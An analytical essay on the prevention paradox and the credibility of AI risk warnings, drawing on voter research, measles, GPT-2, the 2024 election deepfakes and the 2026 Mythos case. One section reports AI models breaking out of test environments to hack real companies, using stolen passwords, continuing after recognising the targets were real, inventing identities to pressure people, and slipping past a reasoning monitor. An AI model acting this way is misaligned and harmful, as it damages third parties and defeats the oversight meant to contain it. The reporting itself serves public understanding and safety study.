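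Voters may have ignored preparedness spending because almost all of it pays for collective projects instead of going directly to individuals. In Healy and Malhotra's tests, voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, as compensation for lost crops does. They gave no detectable credit for collective relief such as clearing debris, even though its results are easy to see. Healy and Malhotra also consider the prevention paradox, in which voters cannot see how bad a disaster would have been without the spending, but their tests support the simpler explanation.

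Later research challenges the idea that voters don't care about prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending on prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief.

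People can support disaster preparation in a survey without having to pay for it, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 referendums in general elections that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved nine of them, a slightly higher rate than for referendums in general. One of the measures they found, in California in 2006, proposed borrowing for flood defences and won 64 per cent of the vote. Healy and Malhotra note that it passed easily even in places that would gain little directly, after Hurricane Katrina had shown in New Orleans what happens when levees fail.

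The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. The researchers told survey respondents what each governor had spent, whereas real voters are much more likely to see news of a relief convoy than of a strengthened levee. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study that traced opposition to a lack of information about the benefits, rather than a lack of experience with disasters. Officials also seem to misread the public. According to Gilens and colleagues, earlier research found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

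Neither study tested voters in the columnist's position. Healy and Malhotra did not measure what voters thought about the danger. Gilens and colleagues defined prevention for their respondents as spending "to prevent a future disaster", so respondents did not have to judge whether the disaster would have happened. Their results are good evidence that people support prevention beforehand, but they do not show that people still give credit for it after several years without a disaster.

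### Why an official might not build the levee

A simple model shows how officials can neglect prevention even when voters want it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flood has a 10 per cent chance of striking during a mayor's term and would do $1 billion of damage. A $20 million levee would halve that chance, saving an average of $50 million in damage in one term alone, so the city should build it.

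The mayor's calculation is different. A flood would cost the mayor 6 percentage points of the vote, but generous relief afterwards would win back 4. The levee makes a flood 5 percentage points less likely, so on average it saves the mayor 5 per cent of the remaining 2 points, or 0.1 of a point. If the tax to pay for it costs 0.3 of a point, a mayor who cares only about re-election will not build it. In general, such a mayor builds only if

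pe(L − R) > k

where p is the chance of a flood without the levee, e is the share of that chance the levee removes, L is the share of the vote lost after a flood, R is the share that relief wins back, and k is the share lost through the tax. The more voters reward relief, the less the mayor has to fear from a flood.

Voters could change the result by rewarding the levee itself, but only if they can tell a good levee from a bad one. Suppose half of the mayors who ask for levee money build sound levees and the other half waste the money. The chance of a term without a flood is 95 per cent under a mayor who builds a sound levee and 90 per cent under a wasteful one. A voter who sees only that no flood came should raise the probability that the money was well spent from 50 per cent to 51 per cent, so it is sensible to withhold credit. In a 2019 model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and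 John Patty, a similar suspicion of officials leads to underinvestment.

It is unclear how much this suspicion matters in practice. Respondents in the survey by Gilens and colleagues did not find the risk of corruption an especially strong reason to prefer relief. If suspicion is the problem, an independent inspection of the levee would help, because voters could learn how good the work is without waiting for a flood.

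Under the model, officials also favour safeguards that voters can see. Healy and Malhotra give the example of airport security, which received large investments and perhaps too much attention after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Poor information can therefore lead either to neglect or to heavy spending on visible measures that do little.

### Measles and the return of a prevented harm

If people drop a working safeguard because they no longer see the harm it prevents, the harm should return. Measles is a recent example. Before a vaccine became available in 1963, the disease infected millions of Americans a year and killed about 400 to 500. The United States eliminated measles in 2000, meaning it no longer spread continuously, so few parents of young children have ever seen a case. The share of kindergarten children with both doses of the vaccine fell from 95.2 per cent in the 2019–20 school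 year to 92.5 per cent in 2024–25, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

This small fall matters because measles is very contagious. A common low estimate is that each patient would infect 12 others if nobody were immune. Two doses protect about 97 per cent of people, so if 95 per cent of a population has had both and people mix at random, each patient infects an average of 0.94 others and an outbreak dies out. At 92.5 per cent coverage, the average is 1.23 and the outbreak grows. At 82 per cent, the coverage among kindergarten children in Gaines County, Texas, it is about 2.5.

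Gaines County was at the centre of a measles outbreak in early 2025 that infected more than 760 people in Texas. The CDC confirmed more than 2,200 cases nationwide that year, up from 285 in 2024 and the most in over three decades. Three people died. The CDC confirmed more than 1,000 cases in the first two months of 2026, many in South Carolina. Canada had more than 5,000 cases in 2025 and lost its elimination status that November.

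These figures are strong evidence that measles returns when vaccination falls, but much weaker evidence that vaccination fell because measles had been rare for so long. The pandemic also interrupted routine appointments, distrust of health authorities grew, and the false claim that the vaccine causes autism had been circulating since 1998. Some parents who refuse the vaccine believe measles is dangerous but fear the injection more. Complacency probably contributed, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from those of the other factors.

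Its role was clearer in Sweden's experience with whooping cough. In the 1960s, a prominent Swedish specialist argued that better living conditions had made the disease milder and questioned whether children still needed the vaccine. Doctors also had reasonable doubts about the vaccine's side effects and effectiveness. Sweden stopped using the vaccine in 1979, whooping cough became common again, and the country resumed vaccination in 1996 with a newer product.

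A lapse of this kind helps show whether the safeguard was preventing harm, because it removes the protection without changing the danger. In the earlier calculation for the water plant, after a year without an attack while the fix was in place, the odds were about 2 to 1 in favour of "no danger" over "real danger, good fix". If the company then removed the fix and another year passed without an attack, the odds would rise to about 10 to 1. An attack in that year would show that the danger was real.

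Measles provides a stricter version of this test, because it returned mainly among people without protection. More than nine in ten American measles patients in 2025 were unvaccinated or had no known vaccination record, although more than nine in ten young schoolchildren had received the vaccine. If the vaccine did nothing, vaccinated people should have been about as common among the patients as in the rest of the population.

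What happens after a safeguard lapses can mislead people if something else changes at the same time, or if they judge the results too soon. Immunity lasts for years, so a country could stop vaccinating against measles and see little difference at first. The original warning may also have been right even if the harm never returns. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination in the 1970s and 1980s, and the disease did not return because vaccination had eradicated it.

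### From tornado sirens to government advisers

Most of this research concerns the public and dangers that recur often. An adviser who warns a government about AI has a smaller and better-informed audience, and the danger may have no precedent. Outcome bias and the tendency to find near misses reassuring probably still apply, since NASA's own staff rated a manager who avoided failure by luck about as highly as a successful one. The mayor's incentives also apply to any minister who must impose a visible burden now to prevent a harm that might not have occurred before the next election.

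The cry-wolf results are much harder to apply to AI. Residents of Alabama may hear several tornado warnings a year, but a government gets few warnings of an AI catastrophe, so officials cannot work out a meaningful false-alarm rate. We cannot predict from tornado studies whether officials would forgive a single warning that no disaster follows or write off the whole field after one conspicuous failure. Responding is also far more burdensome for a government than for a family sheltering in a basement, and the burden may fall on companies with the money and expertise to dispute the warning.

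Unlike residents who hear a siren, officials can question the source of a warning. A minister can ask an adviser how likely the harm is, what would prevent it and how anyone would know if the warning was wrong. The students in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment made better use of imperfect advice when they could see the probability it was based on. An official who asks for that probability before the outcome is known can judge the adviser by more than whether the disaster happened.

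## Whether the problem is built into AI safety expertise

An official can question an AI adviser closely, but the adviser still needs some evidence to show, and loses credibility without it. This problem is built into the field if any expert would lack that evidence, but avoidable if particular experts and companies are at fault. Sceptics reply that the warnings were simply wrong.

### Why the evidence may stay hidden

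AI developers repair many flaws before the public uses a model, so these failures aren't visible in the way an aircraft crash is. When a tester finds that a model will write attack code and the company retrains it, the only people who saw the danger work for the company. They have a good reason not to publish the request that produced the code, but they could still disclose that the flaw existed. Large developers disclose some flaws in system cards, the long reports on testing that accompany major models, but few voters will ever read one.

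Safeguards also affect which harms appear first. Leicht expects good but imperfect safeguards to stop casual troublemakers and leave only groups determined enough to find an obscure loophole or run a stolen model with its protections removed. A serious attack could then come without a rise in minor ones beforehand.

Suppose, with invented figures, that if a model had no safeguards, amateurs would cause 1,000 small incidents a year and well-funded groups would cause two large ones. Safeguards that stop 99 per cent of the small incidents and half of the large ones would leave ten small incidents and one large one a year. An official who is used to one large incident for every 500 small ones would expect ten small incidents a year to mean a large one about once in fifty years, when the true rate is one a year.

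Leicht is mainly concerned with whether politicians will get a warning they can act on, but experts' reputations suffer for the same reason. Until the large attack happens, anyone who recommended expensive safeguards seems to have exaggerated the risk. However, the argument depends on safeguards stopping nearly all small misuse, and Leicht acknowledges that they may stop less of it if open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, catch up with the best models.

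Even when harm occurs, people may not connect it with AI. After a cyberattack on a power grid, they first notice the blackout, and investigators may take months to learn that the hackers had a model's help. By then the government may have tightened security rules for power companies and moved on. Leicht makes a similar point about near misses, such as an AI agent that orders a pathogen from a seller who grows suspicious at the last moment. He proposes getting much better at identifying AI's part in a harm while politicians are still paying attention. If that can be done, this part of the problem is not really structural.

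The most serious AI risk is also the hardest to demonstrate. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They argue that a system able to kill everyone would be too competent to make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive will probably involve a weaker AI and a different danger. If they are right, there can be no smaller version of the catastrophe to learn from, no second try and no comparison case like Italy in Y2K.

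If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how such a system would behave, this is a structural handicap that experts cannot remove by speaking carefully. Critics call this part of their theory unfalsifiable. But the handicap applies to only one kind of warning. Fraud, cyberattacks and fake videos happen at every scale, so an expert who warns about them should be able to point to small cases.

### What experts and companies could do differently

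A developer can check what a filter prevents by running the same model again with the filter switched off, as a later section describes. The effect of phasing out CFCs can't be checked this way, because nobody can rerun the 1990s with CFCs still on sale.

Developers also protect their models unevenly, which allows rough comparisons outside the laboratory. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which a hacker allegedly stole the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, the hacker used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data, and asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it.

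Leicht thought this sort of small-scale misuse might disappear from view, but a newspaper reader could learn about this case within weeks. The comparison is still crude. The hacker may have picked those tools because they were cheap or familiar rather than because Claude would have refused, and we cannot tell from a single case how many attacks better-protected models blocked.

Some experts have damaged their own side by speaking too soon. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, and people ridiculed him. Yudkowsky and Soares generalise from his case in *The Lemoine Effect*. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI first, before the technology justifies it, and others correctly dismiss it. Once the technology has improved, the issue is hard to raise again because people have learned that only fools worry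 about it.

The Lemoine effect is usually presented as avoidable damage. Lemoine could have avoided it, but the problem looks more structural for everyone else, because a careful expert can wait for good evidence but cannot make the most excitable person in the field wait too. Careful experts can say publicly when an alarm is premature, which at least gives officials a way to distinguish them from more excitable colleagues.

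Yudkowsky and Soares find this difficult themselves. They say the world ignored warning signs such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot writing about deadly viruses and a research model trying to give itself more time for a task. But they concede that these systems were weak and posed no major danger, and that nobody knows whether the models were only acting out a role. A reader who hears such episodes called warnings, and then sees nothing follow, learns to dismiss later warnings, as the Lemoine effect describes.

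Other warnings are hard to use because they leave out the remedy. In September 2026 a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, said that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do about it. The date makes the claim easier to check than most. But if 2030 passes without a catastrophe, a forecaster who named no safeguard in advance will have trouble arguing that a safeguard prevented one.

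Aviation has learned from its failures and kept its authority. Yudkowsky and Soares write that American air-crash investigations run to hundreds of pages and have helped keep fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. AI companies, they say, instead retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. They think developers cannot do better because nobody can inspect a model's workings as engineers inspect a burnt wire, though developers had a chance to try in the summer of 2026.

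### When AI models entered real companies' systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for information that would help with their task. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's internal systems.

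Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model was playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which it must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But the environment, built by the testing firm Irregular, had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

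In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python code. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen passwords to get further in. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real firm because it shared a name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the firm was real.

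Other cases soon followed. Meta said that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service during a test by Irregular. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents had acted against real people and organisations. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) describes one run in which an agent invented online identities to pressure someone into approving malicious code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did something of this kind in 9 of 43 runs. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) adds that the models reportedly took no information.

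These episodes are good evidence against the strongest structural claim, that AI safety experts can never point to anything. Companies suffered real break-ins, and the story ran for months. But the way the public learned of them partly supports Leicht. Anthropic looked only after OpenAI's announcement, and neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Google kept quiet for months, as the headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) complains, and confirmed the break-ins after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Without disclosures and a leak, most of these failures would have been invisible to the public. Companies could avoid much of this invisibility by choosing to disclose, but an independent expert cannot make that choice for them.

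The tests also accidentally provided a comparison case without the full safeguards, because the models had their usual safety training but lacked the filters and monitoring used with the public versions. In September Anthropic tested its safeguards on the records of the three main incidents. The filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and a checker that screens Claude Code's actions would have blocked two. A third safeguard, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

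This is useful evidence about e, the share of the danger that safeguards remove, but Anthropic was assessing its own product. The models were also following instructions to attack something. Ordinary users seldom give such instructions, so the episodes are weak evidence of how often such harm would occur in normal use.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. For the September assessment, researchers restarted the model from points in the record after making it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence to suit its task and had been reckless. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful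 action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

That is closer to a crash investigation than Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted, although, as they would have predicted, Anthropic found no definitive root cause. A company that publishes a correction against its own interest gives outsiders some reason to believe its other claims. But Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes the analyst Chirag Mehta's mocking paraphrase of Anthropic's message: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." A visible failure makes it harder to say that nothing happened, but people who already suspect that a company's warnings are a sales pitch can see its admission of failure the same way.

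### The case that the warnings were wrong

Sceptics' reasons for that suspicion long predate chatbots. Mueller describes a century of what he calls cosmic alarmism. After the First World War, a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly because of chemical weapons, but armies hardly used them in the Second World War. Then H. G. Wells announced the end of "everything we call life", the diplomat Joseph Grew thought war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in the world, and the historian Arnold Toynbee expected wars to keep getting worse. The Cold War ended with almost no shots fired. Mueller writes that the alarmists moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and "were left with AI" when those threats subsided.

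In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, adds famine, overpopulation and peak oil to the list. He thinks frightening stories win audiences and that fear leads to bad regulation, which hurts poorer people more than elites.

A record like this is a legitimate reason to start out doubtful. In the terms used earlier, it lowers π, the belief in a warning before anyone knows the outcome. How much it lowers π depends on how confident the failed forecasters were. Grew and Wells were nearly certain, so they were badly wrong. But if ten separate warnings each correctly gave a 10 per cent risk, there would still be about a 35 per cent chance that none of the predicted events happened. Mueller complains that AI alarmists could still call themselves 90 per cent right if humanity survives the decade, but their forecasts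 would have done slightly worse than those of people who gave extinction no chance, and they should say so.

The lists also leave out warnings that came true, and some of the warnings they include were not clearly false alarms. Lewis includes a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and answers that Covid-19 killed 7 million. The pandemic began within a year of that forecast, and the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in its first two years. New varieties of wheat and rice did much to prevent the predicted famines. Lewis says that nuclear war was a real threat to humanity and that dismantling weapons reduced it, so he accepts at least one case of averted harm.

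Lawson examines how such warnings work in politics. He traces a script through thirty years of American cybersecurity policy. In it, experts treat catastrophe as inevitable, assume that the public will panic, and predict that Washington will act only afterwards unless fear of the scenario makes it act sooner. Journalists then report that serious people are worried, as if the worry were evidence. The phrase "the day after" comes from a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. The research organisation RAND turned it into a planning method, and in a 1996 study imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks on the United States. Lawson notes that the United States is now at war with Iran, and that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective part of Iran's response.

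Lawson objects to companies telling these stories to members of Congress to get policies that suit them, not to planning itself. Curi's reporting gives him some support, since the companies' preparations focus largely on educating Congress, and executives want to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company does not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

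His history is better evidence against predictions of collapse than against warnings in general. He lists the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver as fiction, but in part of it government hackers broke into Pentagon networks with widely available tools. Cyberattacks have since cut power in parts of Ukraine and cost companies billions of dollars. Those harms were serious but fell far short of collapse, a pattern much like Y2K's. Governments and companies also spent heavily on defence throughout those thirty years, so the quiet periods do not show how much damage attacks would have done without that spending.

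Other critics look at who issues the warnings. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford publishing a glossy report on the chance that its trucks will burst into flames, and saying it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that most industries answer complaints by demanding more evidence of harm, whereas AI executives point to possible future harm instead of the harm their products do now.

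Newport's comparison is a fair criticism of companies that warn and keep building, but it isn't evidence about whether their warnings are correct. Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) by showing headlines to 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as bias. Politicians have limited time and may behave differently from the public.

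The technology columnist Kevin Roose, who is not a committed sceptic, made the sharpest version of the complaint at a *New York Times* event in December 2024. He said AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". That would be a problem only if advocates had said those particular systems would end the world.

Soon afterwards, one supporter of AI safety work looked for such predictions. She checked several published accusations of crying wolf and found that none cited a specific forecast that had failed. She then asked Twitter users for examples and received none that met her standard. Her critics had mostly treated calls for regulation as predictions. For instance, a 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause but gave no date for a disaster.

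She did find mistakes. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, had proposed strict rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ operations, arguing that they might threaten humanity's existence. Meta had already released a model above that threshold for free, and no disaster followed. People also accused the protest group StopAI of making a similar claim and deleting it, but she could not confirm this.

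The search had limits. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of her followers shared her views. She also set the bar herself, and admitted that it was high. More importantly, Herley and Barnett complain about warnings too vague to falsify, which a search for falsified predictions cannot find. Her result is therefore fairly good evidence against Roose's version of the charge, but it hardly addresses theirs. She did propose a test, writing that it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared within ten years.

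### GPT-2, the model that was "too dangerous to release"

The example critics cite most often is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others and automate spam, so it held back the full version. It first published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), then larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI called this "staged release" and used the nine months to look for misuse and let outside researchers study the risks.

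Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's news stories a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next size down. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text. The company found people discussing misuse but no strong evidence that they were misusing the model.

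Two events make it unlikely that the safeguard explains that absence of misuse. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University built and published their own version of the full model, using about $50,000 of cloud computing, so anyone who wanted such a tool could have it three months before OpenAI released its own. Then OpenAI dropped the restriction entirely. The protection was gone, as with the lapsed vaccines, but this time no wave of fake news followed that anyone could trace to GPT-2.

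GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used it to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes, and submitted them to a government website. They made up more than half of all the comments received, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew the comments. The people who might have exploited the model did not bother, or did so little that nobody noticed.

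As a warning about GPT-2 itself, this was close to a false alarm, so the sceptics have the stronger case about the outcome. The response was still reasonable, since delaying a research model by nine months did little harm. The simplified version of the warning hurt OpenAI. The company had described a staged experiment under uncertainty, but headlines described a machine too dangerous to release, and people have quoted that version whenever a new model arrives. OpenAI could have prevented some of this by stating how likely it thought serious misuse was. The case mostly doesn't fit the structural view, because anyone could check what happened without the safeguard.

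### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

Five years later, the warnings were stronger and focused on 2024, when countries with about half the world's population held national elections. That January, the World Economic Forum, drawing on its annual survey of experts, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years and highlighted AI's role. Many people expected deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio of real people) to mislead voters on a large scale.

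Two days before New Hampshire's primary election in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind it, said he wanted to alert people to the danger of AI. Within weeks, American regulators ruled that existing law banned AI voices in such calls, and they later fined him $6 million.

In February, 20 companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference. They promised to develop ways of labelling AI content, detect deceptive material about candidates and voting, and respond to it quickly. The accord was voluntary and set no penalties.

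The expected surge of AI disinformation did not occur. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that these cases had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation about elections, politics and social topics that its fact-checkers rated during the main elections.

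The companies could point to their safeguards. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the American election, and Meta counted 590,000 refusals of its own. But these figures don't show how many requests were meant to deceive, because a request for a joke picture of Donald Trump counts the same as one for a forged confession.

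Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) that safeguards were not the main reason. They reviewed cases from around the world collected by the magazine *Wired*. Half were not meant to deceive; some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate a speech. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI, by hiring an actor or editing a photograph. They thought that lies spread because people want to hear them, and that partisans who already believe a story do not need a sophisticated fake. The News Literacy Project found that ordinary edited or mislabelled pictures were about seven times as common as AI fakes in its collection of election misinformation.

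Their sample contains only published deepfakes, so it leaves out any that refusals and other safeguards stopped, and those may have been worse. To settle the matter, we need a case where the safeguards were missing. There was one in August 2024, when the chatbot Grok, available on X, began producing images of politicians with few restrictions, although X had signed the accord. Free image models with no effective filter had been available since 2022. Users made many political pictures with these tools, and most of the popular ones were jokes or flattery that nobody would mistake for a photograph.

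Weak demand therefore explains more of the quiet around the 2024 elections than the accord does. Safeguards may have mattered more for cloned voices, since these fakes are harder to spot and a single consultant was able to arrange the New Hampshire call. Counts of viral posts also leave out fakes shared in private messages. Still, Grok did not ruin the elections, and anyone who credits the companies with saving them has to explain why.

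This case again looks more like the avoidable kind of damage than the other. The forecasters saw that the tools were cheap and convincing, and assumed people would use them. Few said how many deepfakes they expected or what a mild year would look like, so afterwards both sides could claim to have been right. GPT-2 and the elections are also easy cases for the sceptics, because both concern persuasion, where fakes compete with many older ways of lying. There may be fewer substitutes for a model that finds unknown flaws in software.

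### Have governments stopped listening?

If failed or forgotten warnings have damaged AI safety experts' credibility, we would expect officials to trust them less than they used to. Hardly anyone has asked officials directly whether they do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. Support for regulation among Republicans rose from a minority to a majority, and many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Surveys of the public also show growing worry. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025, and an AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

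Nothing in these surveys suggests that people have stopped believing AI is dangerous. But a person can fear AI and also distrust the experts who warn about it, particularly if those experts work for the companies that build it, and the surveys do not separate fear of AI from distrust of the experts.

Governments' actions are more informative, though harder to interpret. In 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test models. By February 2025 governments were putting less emphasis on safety. That month the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The prevention paradox would predict roughly this change after two quiet years. But a new American administration, competition with China and hopes of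 economic growth could also explain it, and politicians mostly gave those reasons.

Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) reports that a warning in September 2026 led many members of Congress to call for new rules, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others had been saying similar things for years. The Lemoine effect implies that this repetition should have made the message easier to ignore. However, legislators may have reacted to the summer's break-ins as much as to the warning. Their calls for rules also may not lead to laws, and executives told Curi in October that regulation had no chance of passing for the time being.

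President Trump partly shifted his position. According to the Associated Press, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September. Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence, and in early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails. Yet on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". In Britain, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. He indicated that the agreement should come before a British law.

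These shifts are hard to reconcile with a general collapse of trust. They fit better with Leicht's claim that governments respond to events they can see, since both came after a summer of visible failures and neither followed a report of harm averted. How much of the evidence stays hidden also depends partly on who has access to the testing. Britain's own institute ran the tests and found the nine runs in which Mythos 5 misbehaved, so British officials, unlike those in most countries, did not have to rely on a company's account or wait for a newspaper to find out.

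## The Claude Mythos warning of 2026 and the record of what followed

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that AI would soon make serious cyberattacks much easier. Six weeks later it began publishing a count of the software flaws its models had found and other people were repairing. GPT-2 and the election deepfakes left no such record, so this case is a better test of whether a company can show what a safeguard prevented. The record has not settled the argument, because Anthropic and its critics disagree about which numbers matter.

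Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, the model that uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a security test. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

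Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models before long, and wrote that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It therefore kept the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software first. Anthropic also promised them up to $100 million of free use.

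This was close to a conditional warning, since it named a harm and a safeguard, but it gave no probability or deadline. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, added a timeframe for part of the warning, stating that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

### "Overstated" after six weeks

Officials in several countries met banks to discuss the risk, and bank staff began fixing weaknesses in their systems. The change was sharpest in Washington, where Donald Trump had revoked the previous administration's order on safety testing on his first day back in office. By early May, the White House was considering rules for new models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos.

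On 20 May, Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported that many security professionals thought the reaction had gone too far. They gave several reasons:

- Finding flaws was already easy. A researcher with early access to Mythos said AI had been turning up "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months or years. The hard part was checking the bugs and fixing them without breaking anything.
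- The model needed a lot of computing power and a well-designed set of tools around it. Anthony Grieco of Cisco compared an unprepared user to a cyclist in a Formula One car.
- Criminals were doing well without it. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, said some ransomware attacks took less than an hour, and that most threats did not involve AI at all.

These are good reasons to doubt that Mythos would cause a sudden wave of attacks, but weaker reasons to doubt the longer-term danger. If people already find more flaws than they can fix, a model that finds still more will add to the backlog, and attackers need only one unfixed flaw. The need for computing power was also temporary. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street told a panel that the industry would solve that problem "pretty quickly".

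The same article reported that on 11 May Google had announced the first known case of a major crime group using AI to discover a previously unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale. Six weeks without a disaster was weak evidence against the warning, since only Anthropic's partners had Mythos.

In June the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. The review separates two abilities that the debate had treated as one, discovering a flaw and writing an exploit (the code that takes advantage of the flaw). On a combined index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

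The evidence on discovery was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly catalogued serious vulnerabilities was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The rise coincided with Glasswing, but spending on the search also surged at that time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. When Mythos examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor vulnerability and reported four other issues that turned out not to be vulnerabilities. The practitioners were therefore partly right about discovery, while Anthropic's claim about exploits held up well.

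Sceptics had also pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos on many tests and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos, and others used tests that both models had nearly mastered. GPT-5.5 is also a poor example of a model released without safeguards, because OpenAI had restricted it to partners in a "trusted access" programme, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

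### What happened to the executive order

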